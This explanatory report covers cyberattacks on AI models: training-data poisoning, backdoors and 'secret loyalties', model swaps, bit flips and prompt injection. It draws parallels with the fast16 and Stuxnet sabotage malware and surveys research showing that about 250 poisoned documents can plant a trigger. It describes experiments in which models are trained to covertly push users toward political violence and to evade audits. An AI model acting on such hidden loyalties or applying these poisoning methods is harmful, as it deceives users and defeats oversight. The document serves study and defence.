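# Cyberattacks on AI models: poisoning, corruption and disabling as offensive operations

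## What it means to attack an AI model

An attack on an AI model is a deliberate act that makes the model less capable, makes it serve the attacker, or disables it. Most of the models at issue are large language models, the systems behind chatbots, coding assistants and software agents. Their behaviour depends on *weights*, the many billions of numbers that a large model learns in training. Anyone who changes the weights, or the process that produces them, changes the model's behaviour for everyone who uses it.

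*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes attackers who want to slow an AI system down, flood its output with false alarms or erode its accuracy, whereas intruders have traditionally wanted passwords, files or a foothold from which to move through a network. Smith and Ingram, who work at Sandia, a US national laboratory, add that breaking into the computers around a model is often easier than carrying out the mathematical attacks that fill the academic literature, provided the attacker can get in.

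### From web text to running service

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides model development into stages, from data collection to updates after release. An attacker's options at each stage depend on what they can access. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes between controlling the training data, controlling the model itself, controlling documents that a running system will read, and being able only to send queries.

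Developers begin by collecting text from across the internet, filtering out harmful material and removing duplicates. Since anyone can publish on the internet, *data poisoning* (placing material in training data to change what the model learns) can begin without any access to the developer. For example, an attacker might buy some of the web domains listed in a public dataset and change their pages. However, the attacker has little control and cannot know whether the text will survive filtering, enter the final training mix or have the intended effect. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, call the method "spray and pray".

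*Pretraining*, the first and largest training stage, then runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model processes the collected text, and the training software keeps adjusting the weights to reduce its errors. An attacker inside the computing cluster could tamper with that software so that training slows down or goes subtly wrong. The attacker would need access to the developer's internal systems or a supplier's. Smith and Ingram report that in late 2022 someone uploaded a malicious package under the name of a component of PyTorch, a widely used library for building models. It collected user names and system files. An attacker could use the same route to deliver code that interferes with training.

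In *post-training*, developers use curated examples and feedback to turn the pretrained model into an assistant or agent. Companies keep most of this material private, so poisoning it generally takes an insider, or an intruder with an insider's access, who can read the filtering code and write examples that pass it. Outsiders do have one way to poison it. Banerjee and Aarne point out that where a company trains on its users' ratings, a coordinated group could rate bad answers as good.

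Developers save *checkpoints*, which are copies of the weights, throughout training. Someone with write access to that storage could delete or alter them, or replace them with weights prepared elsewhere, which is called a *model swap*. Publicly downloadable models are more exposed, because an attacker can upload a doctored copy to a public repository and wait for others to download it. Operators also compress many models before running them, for instance by storing each weight as an 8-bit integer instead of a 32-bit number. Researchers cited by Smith and Ingram have used that conversion to trigger malicious behaviour.

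At deployment, the operator loads the weights into the memory of many machines and connects the model to a chat window, search tools or company files. An attacker who reaches those machines could stop them or change the weights in memory, for example with a *bit flip*, which changes one stored binary digit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. An attacker with only a user account has a weaker method, which is to send queries that consume unusual amounts of computation. NIST calls this an energy-latency attack. Developers also keep updating the model, often with data from its use, which reopens the earlier routes of attack.

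### Theft, corruption and disabling

Information security aims to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, integrity means that data and systems are free of tampering, and availability means that systems work when people need them. Stealing a model's weights violates confidentiality, secretly changing its weights or training data violates integrity, and causing an outage violates availability.

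Banerjee and Aarne consider integrity the neglected property of the three. Companies guard against outages because they immediately cost revenue. The research organisation RAND has published a framework for protecting weights from theft, though developers have only partly implemented it. Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent framework for tampering.

These properties overlap. Banerjee and Aarne treat poisoning that degrades a model as an integrity attack, whereas NIST lists poisoning under availability as well, reasoning that users lose reliable access to a service that no longer works properly. An attack that makes a model slow and expensive to run fits either category. Researchers can therefore classify the same experiment differently.

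Sorting attacks by what the attacker wants avoids some of this trouble:

- *Model sabotage* makes a model less capable, less reliable or more costly to run.
- *Model subversion* makes a model act for the attacker.
- A *disabling attack* makes a model unavailable, for example by destroying its weights or stopping the machines that run it.

The first two terms come from Banerjee and Aarne, who exclude disabling attacks because they class them as a matter of availability. They consider sabotage fairly easy to notice, because developers constantly measure performance and would see a drop in the scores. Disabling attacks are even easier to notice and require little knowledge of AI. An attacker can disable a model by deleting or encrypting its weights and every backup.

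### From bias to secret loyalty

Banerjee and Aarne rank forms of subversion by sophistication. The simplest is systematic ideological bias, such as a slant in favour of the Chinese Communist Party. They consider this the least worrying form because a consistent slant will show up when evaluators repeatedly ask the model the same political questions. Removing the bias is harder than finding it, and people disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

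A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the *trigger*, is present. For example, a coding assistant might write sound code for most customers but introduce subtle flaws when the surrounding files show that it is working for a government agency. Ordinary tests miss a backdoor unless they happen to include the trigger. A secret loyalty is the extreme case. A model with one would need no fixed trigger and would pursue the attacker's interests across many situations, adapting its conduct and concealing this from others. Banerjee and Aarne stress that the method of attack may be the same as for a simple backdoor, and that the difference lies in how capable the model is.

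In the laboratory, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion weights. Outside the laboratory, Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that entered the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 and let users bypass its safety guardrails. The evidence for sabotage is older and smaller in scale. NIST lists poisoning attacks that researchers devised to ruin the performance of classifiers and neural networks.

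Fully developed secret loyalties remain a forecast. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme on someone else's behalf, but that models might gain them in the near future. This judgement needs to be reassessed with each generation of models.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built something in between. They further trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an openly available model, to encourage users towards extreme acts, such as political violence, that favoured one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views leaning that way. In test conversations that met this condition, all three models showed the behaviour about 70 per cent of the time. When the conversation concerned a different politician, they showed it at most 1 per cent of the time. A simple backdoor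 triggered by a fixed phrase was far easier to install. It worked every time after fewer than 1,000 training examples, while the loyalty took about 60,000. The loyalty's trigger was flexible, but the models did no planning on the politician's behalf, so the experiment makes the far end of the scale more plausible but does not demonstrate it.

Laboratory results like these are easy to over-interpret. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, grades evidence by whether it comes from a controlled experiment, a weakness in a released system, a confirmed incident or a hypothesis. A backdoor that researchers planted in their own copy of a model is not evidence that the original vendor planted one. Matsuoka also analyses a compound scenario in which a signal activates a dormant rule spread across many AI agents, causing them to destroy data. Experiments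 or incidents have shown each part of this scenario, but Matsuoka found no public case of all the parts occurring together in evidence up to 5 August 2026.

### Neighbouring attacks and two hard cases

Several better-known attacks involve AI models without changing their weights. One is theft, although a thief can study the stolen weights and use them to prepare a doctored version. Another is the use of adversarial inputs. In a classic demonstration, a faint pattern of noise added to a photograph of a school bus caused an image classifier to label it an ostrich, but the classifier would still have recognised the next clean photograph. *Prompt injection* hides instructions in text that a language model processes, such as an email or a web page. According to NIST, it works because these models receive instructions and data through the same channel. Once the operator removes the email and anything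 the system has saved from it, the model behaves as before. Criminals who use a model to write malware are using it as a tool to attack some other system.

A poisoned document store is harder to classify. Many organisations connect a model to a collection of documents, from which software fetches relevant passages and adds them to each question. An attacker who plants false documents there can mislead users for months, and a planted instruction can remain inactive until a certain topic comes up. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, counts the corruption of such stores as data poisoning. NIST associates indirect prompt injection with control over documents that a system reads while running. Matsuoka calls the result a contextual implant and reserves the term "model-weight backdoor" for behaviour encoded in the weights.

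Matsuoka's distinction is the most useful one for anyone who has to repair the damage. Someone who replaces the model still has to clean a poisoned document store, and cleaning the store won't remove a backdoor in the weights. The store is therefore separate from the model, even when attacks on the two produce the same symptoms. But if a developer later trains a model on the store's contents, the planted documents become poisoned training data.

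The other hard case is a vendor that changes its own model. Vendors do this often, and customers usually want them to. If customers dislike an announced update, that is a commercial dispute. But Banerjee and Aarne define integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications", which covers changes that are authorized but hidden. A chief executive who secretly had the company's model trained to be personally loyal to them might have every technical permission required and would still be subverting it.

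In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic's model Claude a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to give up contractual bans on using it for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The law firm Willkie (2026) noted that the statute it took to apply requires a finding that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system, which is close to the terms used in this report. The courts have split. In August a federal court in California found that the government had acted without an articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under a different law. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court saw "ample support" for the label, with one judge dissenting, and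 *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the majority as finding a national-security "risk" in Claude's continued use. The risk that a vendor might tamper with its model is a reason for caution in buying it, but it is not an attack unless someone has actually made the change.

### Why a model is harder to inspect than a program

Programmers write ordinary software as explicit instructions that other programmers can read. A backdoor in such software is a passage of code, and a comparison with last week's version shows which lines are new. A model instead learns its behaviour from examples, and Bengio and colleagues describe the inner workings of current models as poorly understood. Each training step shifts a great many weights by small amounts, so two successive checkpoints will differ almost everywhere, and comparing them does not show which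 differences matter.

Developers can use a checksum, a short code derived from a file, to confirm that nobody has replaced the weights since training. Banerjee and Aarne recommend this defence against model swaps. It doesn't detect data poisoning, because the weights are already corrupted when training ends. Crude tampering is easier to detect, since weights set to zero are visible on inspection and random noise raises the model's error sharply compared with earlier records.

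The remaining option is to test behaviour from outside, but a trigger can be a phrase, a date, a language, the name of a software tool or a combination of these, and nobody can try them all. Lamerton and Roger tested their altered models with five standard questioning techniques. Auditors who did not know which politician the loyalty served never found it, even when they knew what circumstances activated it. When they knew the politician, no technique succeeded in more than 17 per cent of attempts. The samples were small, with 30 attempts for each combination of model and technique, and the tests did not include methods that examine the weights directly.

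### When an attack is an offensive cyber operation

An *offensive cyber operation* is a deliberate intrusion into or manipulation of computer systems to deny, degrade, disrupt or destroy something of an adversary's. Technique alone does not determine whether an attack on a model qualifies. In 2016 users of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, quickly changed its behaviour, and a hostile intelligence service could corrupt a model through user feedback in much the same way. An author who fills a website with nonsense to spoil it as training data for AI companies is protesting. The CyberPeace Institute, a non-governmental organisation in Geneva, classifies attacks by actor and purpose, using "cyberoperation" for those by states and state-sponsored groups with political, military or strategic goals. This clearly covers Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear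 centrifuges, but not Pliny the Liberator, who works alone.

US military doctrine likewise classifies a mission by the intent behind it. The last public edition dates from 2018, according to DefenseScoop's *New DOD doctrine officially outlines and defines ‘expeditionary cyberspace operations’*. In that edition, degrading a target means removing part of its capacity, disrupting it means stopping it completely for a time, and destroying it means damaging it beyond repair. It also describes manipulation, in which a network may seem to run normally until the effects appear elsewhere. Model sabotage corresponds to degrading, and disabling attacks correspond to disrupting or destroying. Subversion is closest to manipulation.

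Not all of these definitions cover poisoning from outside. The CyberPeace Institute refers to penetrating a target's computers or networks, but Hershkovitz emphasises that a poisoner may not need to breach a protected system and can instead leave corrupted material where developers are likely to collect it. Under the institute's wording, a government that did this would not have carried out a cyber operation. A definition that includes manipulation covers the case if the government had an adversary and an effect in mind. That intent would be difficult to prove from the text of a web page, since a prankster could have published the same words.

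## Earlier sabotage by software, from fast16 to Stuxnet

Fast16 and Stuxnet, two pieces of malware from the 2000s, are examples of covert manipulation. Fast16 falsified the results of engineering simulations. Stuxnet damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran while the plant's screens showed normal readings. In both cases people kept trusting a sabotaged computer, though neither attack involved an AI model. Researchers have studied Stuxnet since 2010. Fast16 became publicly known only in April 2026, although its one surviving copy is older than any known copy of Stuxnet.

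### How fast16 found its targets

SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, gave the first public description in *fast16* (2026). While looking for early malware built around Lua, a small scripting language, the team found a Windows program that someone had uploaded years before to VirusTotal, a site that scans suspicious files. Almost no antivirus product flagged it. According to Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, one of the researchers found the file in 2019 but could not work out its purpose for years, until he and a colleague turned to AI for help.

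Timestamps from the build tools date the program to 30 August 2005 and the driver inside it to 19 July 2005. A developer can forge these timestamps, but the driver does not run on Windows 7 or later, which fits a 2005 date.

A driver is software that runs in the core of the operating system. This one loaded when the computer started and sat between the disk and every program that read files from it. It looked for files whose names ended in .EXE and that had text beginning with "Intel" at a particular place. Intel's compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, often leaves that mark, so the driver's developers evidently knew how their target software was built.

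When a file passed, the driver compared its code with 101 rules, most of which described short sequences of machine instructions. Where a rule matched, the driver changed the instructions as they loaded from disk into memory. The file on disk did not have to change, so the engineers could have run a genuine copy of their software and still got false results. Most of the changes only redirected the program from one place to another, but one inserted a large block of arithmetic that rescaled the program's numbers.

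SentinelLABS ran the patterns against a large collection of software from the period. Fewer than ten files matched two or more patterns, and nearly all were tools for precise physical calculation. The strongest candidates were LS-DYNA, which simulates crashes and explosions; PKPM, a Chinese package for designing buildings; and MOHID, a Portuguese system for modelling water.

An engineer who doubts a simulation can run it again on another computer. Fast16 could defeat this check because the program that carried its driver was also a worm. It copied itself to other Windows machines through shared folders, relying on weak or default administrator passwords, and installed the driver there too, so a second computer in the same building would give the same wrong answer. The worm did not spread to machines that had any of 18 security products installed. Symantec's *Fast16*, an analysis from May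 2026, adds that the worm checked each new machine's address and infected only those on the local network. This made discovery by outsiders less likely, but a calculation run at another institution would have come out right.

### What it did to the calculations

Within days of the first publication, Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026) analyzed the inserted arithmetic without being certain which program it belonged in. The code did nothing until a quantity in the simulation reached five times a reference value. It then set up an artificial response in three parts. Below a lower threshold it left the simulation's value alone, above an upper threshold it substituted a fixed value, and between the two it followed a straight line. The thresholds and the line did not change after that. The code also contained numbers, among them 60, 48 and 19, for which Reversemode could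 find no unit. Reversemode guessed that the target was a simulation of how materials behave under stress, and that the aim was to make something look stronger than it was.

Symantec confirmed that LS-DYNA was a target and identified another, a similar program called AUTODYN. It found that the code became active only when the user had chosen one of a few mathematical models, mostly ones for high explosives, and that tampering began when the density of the simulated material passed 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Someone using the same software to model a car crash would therefore have got correct results. According to Symantec, uranium reaches that density only when explosives compress it in an implosion device, the type of nuclear weapon in which a shock wave squeezes a core until a chain reaction starts. The numbers 60 and 48 reappear in Symantec's account as densities, and 19 is close to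 the density of uranium metal under ordinary conditions.

In LS-DYNA, the code reduced the stress values, which here represent the pressure inside the material. The values fell linearly as density rose, from the true figure at a density of 30 to what would be 1 per cent of it at 60. At 33, the density Symantec used in its own test, they would already be down to about 90 per cent. The AUTODYN routine worked similarly, with slopes that led towards 8 to 42 per cent, depending on the version of the software. A third, cruder routine immediately cut an output to 10 per cent and kept it there.

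The 101 rules fall into nine or ten groups, each written for a different build of the two programs. The attackers seem to have added one group for an older version after covering a newer one. Symantec suggests that the users went back to the older version after getting odd results, and that the attackers followed them. If so, someone was telling the attackers which software the engineers were using. Symantec calls this evidence anecdotal.

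### Authorship, victims and effect

The evidence about who made fast16 is indirect. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). They included a list of driver names that the agency's operators could use to identify other malware on a machine and see how to react to it. The entry for fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on". This suggests that the NSA knew of the driver and considered it friendly, but the agency itself, another part of the US government or an ally could have made it. Zero Day concludes that the United States, Israel or another ally probably did.

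Iran is the most likely victim. David Albright, a physicist who founded the Institute for Science and International Security, told Zero Day that he could not exclude North Korea or Syria, but that the timing, the access required and the focus on uranium pointed to Iran. Academic publications show that both programs were used in Iran in those years. The Institute for Science and International Security (2024) also found many recent Iranian studies that involve modelling relevant to nuclear explosives, though such later work is weak evidence about 2005.

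The developers built the surviving copy of fast16 in 2005, but US intelligence judged in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons work in 2003. Israeli and German agencies believed the work had resumed by 2005. Albright thinks it continued on a much smaller scale and mostly on computers, which would have made the simulations a more valuable target.

The malware's effect is even harder to establish, because nobody knows whether the victims ever found it. According to Zero Day, the false figures showed that the core had not reached the necessary pressure, so that the engineers would keep reworking a design that was not at fault. Albright expects that this wasted time and money and damaged morale, but he doubts that any of the false numbers were used in hardware.

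Symantec is more cautious, and its report leaves open whether the engineers saw a false failure, a false success or merely strange results. In its test, the tampered simulation compressed the material more than it should have, as expected if the material resisted compression less. A user might therefore have seen too low a pressure alongside too high a density.

That mismatch is one reason an expert might have noticed something. The code altered single outputs without adjusting the quantities that depend on them, so the values no longer agreed. Albright told Zero Day that a drop of 1 to 5 per cent would probably not have looked unusual. On the line Symantec describes for LS-DYNA, however, the drop stays within 5 per cent only up to a density of about 31.5. Simulations well above that density would have produced less believable figures. Even then, the engineers would probably have blamed their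 model or the software vendor, since few people in 2005 would have suspected sabotage.

### Stuxnet's first attack: pressure

SentinelLABS describes fast16 as at least five years older than Stuxnet, counting from Stuxnet's discovery in 2010. But according to Zero Day's chronology, the two were in preparation at the same time. Stuxnet's operators registered internet domains for it in November 2005, tested it in the United States in early 2006 and had it installed in Iran in the autumn of 2007.

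Stuxnet targeted Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning a uranium gas so fast that the lighter and heavier atoms begin to separate. Iran used an old centrifuge design, the IR-1, in groups of 164 called cascades, each divided into 15 stages. These centrifuges broke often, and Iran's engineers had built a protection system that let a cascade keep running when they did. If a centrifuge began to vibrate, valves cut it off from the rest. If this raised the pressure in a stage, an exhaust valve let gas out.

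*To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) showed how the first version of Stuxnet used this protection system to do harm. The malware infected the system's Siemens controllers, small computers that read the sensors and operate the valves. Each controller could manage up to six cascades, or 984 centrifuges. Stuxnet placed itself between the plant's control program and the equipment, and most of the time it passed signals along unchanged.

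When a particular combination of conditions occurred in the plant, the malware recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings and then played them back in a loop. The control program kept running on these false readings, but its commands no longer reached the valves. The operators' screens and the automatic alarms received the same looped readings.

While this display ran, Stuxnet closed valves so that gas kept entering the cascade but could not get out normally. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), which builds on Symantec's reading of the code, found that the attack cut off 110 of the 164 centrifuges, leaving the other 54 to take the gas. The exhaust valves should then have opened, but Langner believes, with some uncertainty, that Stuxnet had recalibrated the pressure sensors so that any pressure counted as normal.

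The attack ended after a fixed time or when the plant reached certain conditions, such as pressure near the gas inlet at five times the usual level. The Institute for Science and International Security calculated that a fivefold rise would bring the gas close to the point where it solidifies on the wall of the spinning rotor and unbalances it. One run could have destroyed up to 30 centrifuges in a cascade, or in the worst case all 54.

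Langner doubts that the attackers wanted even that much. If they had let the pressure rise, the gas would have solidified and hundreds of centrifuges on each controller would have crashed at once. Iranian engineers could then have found the cause fairly easily from the wreckage. Instead, the attackers wrote code that closely monitored the pressure and the state of the centrifuges and stopped the attack before a crash. Langner concludes that they meant to strain the rotors so that they would fail early, perhaps weeks after the attack and during normal operation.

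Whether it worked is uncertain. The Institute for Science and International Security noted that up to 20 per cent of the centrifuges crashed during the plant's first phase, close to its estimate of 18 per cent for the likely damage to a cascade. Output per centrifuge also fell sharply in late 2008 and early 2009. But Iran was new to running such a plant, and incompetence could explain such a failure rate without any malware.

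### Stuxnet's second attack: speed

In 2009 the attackers switched to a much simpler method. According to the institute, they wanted to break more centrifuges than the pressure attack could. Langner points out that the pressure attack depended on details of the plant that Iran later changed, so it would have stopped working. He also speculates from the style of the code that new people had taken charge who worried less about being discovered.

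The new version targeted different controllers, the ones that controlled rotor speed. The normal speed was 63,000 revolutions per minute. Stuxnet raised the speed setting to 84,600 for fifteen minutes, which pressed the gas harder against the rotor wall. About a month later, it lowered the setting to 120 revolutions per minute and then returned it to normal, over some fifty minutes. As an IR-1 rotor speeds up or slows down, it passes through several speeds at which it vibrates and can break.

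The centrifuges may never have reached the speeds that Stuxnet ordered. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, thought fifteen minutes might be too short for a centrifuge to reach the top speed, which was close to the fastest its aluminium rotor could survive. When Stuxnet ordered the centrifuges to slow down, they might have lost less than a fifth of their normal speed before the time ran out.

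This time Stuxnet suspended the plant's control program throughout the attack instead of making a recording. Display software in such a plant reads speeds from the controller's memory, which nothing updated during the suspension. Any screen showing rotor speed would have kept showing the last normal figures, and these would have looked right because the rotors normally turn at a constant speed.

Langner says the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet is that the attack on centrifuge speed replayed recorded data. Aanonsen (2025) still repeats it in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*, writing that the operators were looking at recordings from weeks before while the centrifuges changed speed.

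The speed attack was easier to discover. An engineer who examined an infected controller could have seen that its program had stopped for up to an hour. Langner adds that experienced staff would have recognised the sound of 164 centrifuges slowing down and speeding up again if they had taken off their ear protection.

Even so, the attackers again held back. They left the protection system working during the speed attack, although they already had the code to disable it and doing so would have caused far more damage. Langner attributes this restraint to Iran's reserves. In the summer of 2010 Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in store. He estimates that wrecking every operating machine at once would have delayed the programme by no more than two years, which is also his estimate of the delay Stuxnet caused. Slow, unexplained breakage delayed Iran as much and also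 made its engineers doubt their own competence. Langner inferred these motives from the code and the plant. They fit the evidence well, but timid or divided attackers might have written similar code.

### Centrifuges lost and time lost

The usual figure for Stuxnet's damage is about 1,000 centrifuges. It comes from a preliminary assessment that Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security published in December 2010. They had no access to the Natanz plant and relied on quarterly reports by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visited it.

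The trouble was mostly in one of the plant's modules, which held 18 cascades. In June 2009, 12 of them were enriching uranium. By November only six were, and the agency's next report, in February 2010, listed centrifuges in 11 of the 18 as disconnected. Albright and colleagues concluded that Iran had removed and replaced about 1,000 machines in late 2009 or early 2010, over a tenth of the 8,692 installed at the peak. They inferred from the removal that the machines had broken.

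Iranian officials gave some support to the idea of an attack. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that hostile software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges", but the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said his staff had caught the virus before it did harm.

The assessment is heavily qualified. Officials close to the IAEA put ordinary failures at up to 10 per cent a year, or roughly 870 centrifuges in a plant of that size. Losing 1,000 within a few months was therefore abnormal, but of the same order of magnitude. A batch of badly made parts could have caused the loss, although that would not explain why the machines had run for so long before failing.

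Stuxnet also looked for frequency converters, which set motor speed, from two particular manufacturers, but the authors could not confirm that Natanz had them. They also did not know whether separate safety systems had limited the damage. The plant's production of low-enriched uranium, which Iran could enrich further for a bomb, rose during the same months in which the centrifuges disappeared.

Later writers have often dropped these reservations. Aanonsen, citing the 2010 assessment among other sources, gives an estimate of "over a thousand centrifuges" destroyed by Stuxnet. The 2010 assessment itself put its finding as a question in the title and called Stuxnet "a reasonable explanation", which is still a fair description of the evidence.

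Sources agree even less about how much Stuxnet delayed Iran's programme. Langner estimated two years, but his paper gives no calculation. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, examined the related data and found the evidence of impact "circumstantial and inconclusive". She judged the 2009 version neither very effective nor well timed, and thought that Tehran might even have gained from it. According to Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran’s nuclear program* (2013), her reasons were that the worm revealed weaknesses Iran would otherwise not have known about, and that the number of centrifuges grew after the worm was discovered.

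Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium also grew, from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 kilograms in 2013, according to the Cato Institute, a US think tank. Cato quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay, who thinks Stuxnet produced at best a "temporary slow-down" in the rate of enrichment.

The dispute is partly about what to measure. In early 2011 the Pakistani newspaper Dawn quoted another report, according to which Stuxnet had delayed the centrifuge programme in 2010 and helped to slow its expansion, but had not delayed the build-up of enriched uranium. Both claims can be true, because Iran had spare centrifuges and could feed more gas into the ones that still ran. The stockpile's growth after 2010 does not prove that Stuxnet had no effect, since it might have grown faster without the attack. But nobody can observe that alternative, and the public record of the operation, as Aanonsen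 notes, depends on opaque and selectively available sources. A delay of some months in expanding the plant is plausible, but the evidence does not establish a two-year delay in reaching a bomb.

### What covert sabotage of this kind required

Fast16 and Stuxnet shared five features: access to the target, knowledge of the process, a selective payload, false feedback and a plausible innocent explanation for the trouble.

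**Access.** The control systems at Natanz were not connected to the internet. Zero Day reports that a Dutch mole installed the first version of Stuxnet. Langner describes a route through contractors, who worked inside the plant with laptops that were less well protected than its own systems. The 2009 version could spread by itself over local networks and USB sticks, which suggests to him that the attackers had lost their direct way in. It reached roughly 100,000 computers worldwide, and an antivirus company in Belarus found it. Nobody has publicly explained how fast16 first entered its target network. If its makers did follow their victims from one software version to the next, they needed continuing access to the network, or at least continuing information about it.

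Both operations took more work to understand the target process than to break into the computers. Stuxnet's makers had to know how the valves, sensors and rotors at Natanz behaved together, including equipment details that Iran had not declared to the IAEA. Langner argues that they must have tested the malware on a working cascade filled with real uranium gas, because empty centrifuges respond quite differently. Fast16's makers had to understand the physics of a nuclear implosion and the internal workings of two commercial programs, and to know which of the many available models their victims would choose.

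Both fast16 and Stuxnet stayed inactive on almost every machine they could reach. Stuxnet changed speeds only after finding enough of the right frequency converters, and fast16 waited for dense, shocked material in a simulated explosion. This selectivity reduced the number of people who might notice something odd, but it also made the attacks brittle. A new version of the targeted software could disable fast16 until its makers wrote more rules, and a rearranged cascade could disable Stuxnet's pressure attack.

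Engineers rely on instruments and programs to judge a process. Stuxnet's false readings hid physical damage to centrifuges elsewhere in the building. With fast16, the false results were themselves the damage, because the victims were producing only numbers at that stage. Neither attack could falsify all the evidence, since the centrifuges still made noise and the quantities that fast16 left alone no longer agreed with the ones it changed.

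Failures caused by sabotage could plausibly be blamed on ordinary faults. The IR-1 centrifuge had a long history of breaking down, and the control-room screens at Natanz routinely showed some centrifuges as isolated, so a few more failures looked normal. Iran's weapon designers had also run into design problems and gaps in their knowledge before 2003, according to documents that Israel obtained in 2018, so a disappointing simulation would have looked like another such problem. This kind of cover weakens once the victim learns of a single attack. After 2010, Iranian engineers had reason to suspect sabotage behind any glitch, which reduced their confidence in their own equipment but also meant that the next saboteur could no longer count on them to blame themselves.

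## Poisoning training data from outside

An attacker can poison the public web without getting into a closed network, which the makers of fast16 and Stuxnet had to do. But enough of the poison has to reach the training data, and its effect has to last through post-training. Researchers have tested each step since late 2025, but nobody has publicly carried out the whole sequence against a commercial model.

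### Why a few documents can be enough

Pretraining reduces a model's errors in predicting the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Suppose a string of characters that almost nobody uses appears in a few hundred documents, always followed by nonsense. A model that learns to expect nonsense after the string makes smaller errors on those documents. Its predictions on other documents don't get worse, because the string never appears in them, so training on clean text never corrects this expectation.

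A false statement about a familiar subject is much harder to plant. If a few hundred pages give Madrid as the capital of Portugal, the model also trains on a great many pages that give Lisbon, and learning the false claim would increase its errors on all of them.

In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) worked out the mathematics for a very small case, a program that sorts data into two classes. An attacker takes a share π of the examples in one class, adds a trigger pattern of strength α, and gives them the other class's label. The question is how strong the trigger must be for the program to assign that label to data containing it.

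If the model can only weigh features that were fixed before training, the poison works by shifting the average of the examples. Success then depends on πα², where π is the amount of poison and α is the strength of the trigger, so an attacker with a hundredth of the poison needs a trigger ten times as strong. A model that forms new features as it trains, as modern neural networks do, develops a detector for the trigger itself. Success then depends on πα⁴, and an attacker with a hundredth of the poison needs a trigger only about three times as strong. In both cases the effect on ordinary accuracy shrinks with the square of π, so a tenth of the poison has about a hundredth of the effect.

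This theory describes a single artificial neuron, and Seddik and Seddik support it with experiments on small image datasets. It makes it plausible that a small dose of poison can work. But the trigger strength it requires still depends on the poisoned share of the training data, so it does not explain why the number of poisoned documents an attack needs should stay constant as the training data grows. The evidence for that constant number comes from experiments.

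### 250 documents at every size tested

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a standard ratio for using computation efficiently, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set and repeated every combination three times, which made 72 models.

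The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this with perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is, comparing what each model wrote with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 meant visibly broken text. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by over 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the training text for a 600-million-weight model and 0.00016 per cent for the 13-billion-weight model. The largest models processed more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text gave them no visible protection.

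To test a second behaviour, switching from English to German, the researchers resumed training Pythia, an openly available model with 6.9 billion weights, from a checkpoint halfway through. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1 to 5 per cent and found that success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had processed, whatever their share. Packing many of these examples into the same training step made them less effective. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of training steps with poisoned text to learn the behaviour, however much of it each step contains.

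They tested one harmful behaviour, compliance with dangerous requests, but only by poisoning the smaller, curated datasets used later in training, which outsiders can rarely reach. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

Gibberish and German are about as simple as planted behaviour can be, and the researchers chose them partly because they could measure them straight after pretraining. They did not post-train their models, and they describe earlier evidence on whether backdoors survive post-training as inconclusive. When they continued training the Pythia model on clean text, the switch to German slowly faded, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to a simple triggered response in a model that has not been through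 post-training.

### From a web page to the training data

Souly and colleagues put their poison directly into the training data, which an outsider cannot do. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much text planted on the open web would end up in training data. They studied comment sections, where strangers can add text to pages they do not own, and used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use as a source of training text.

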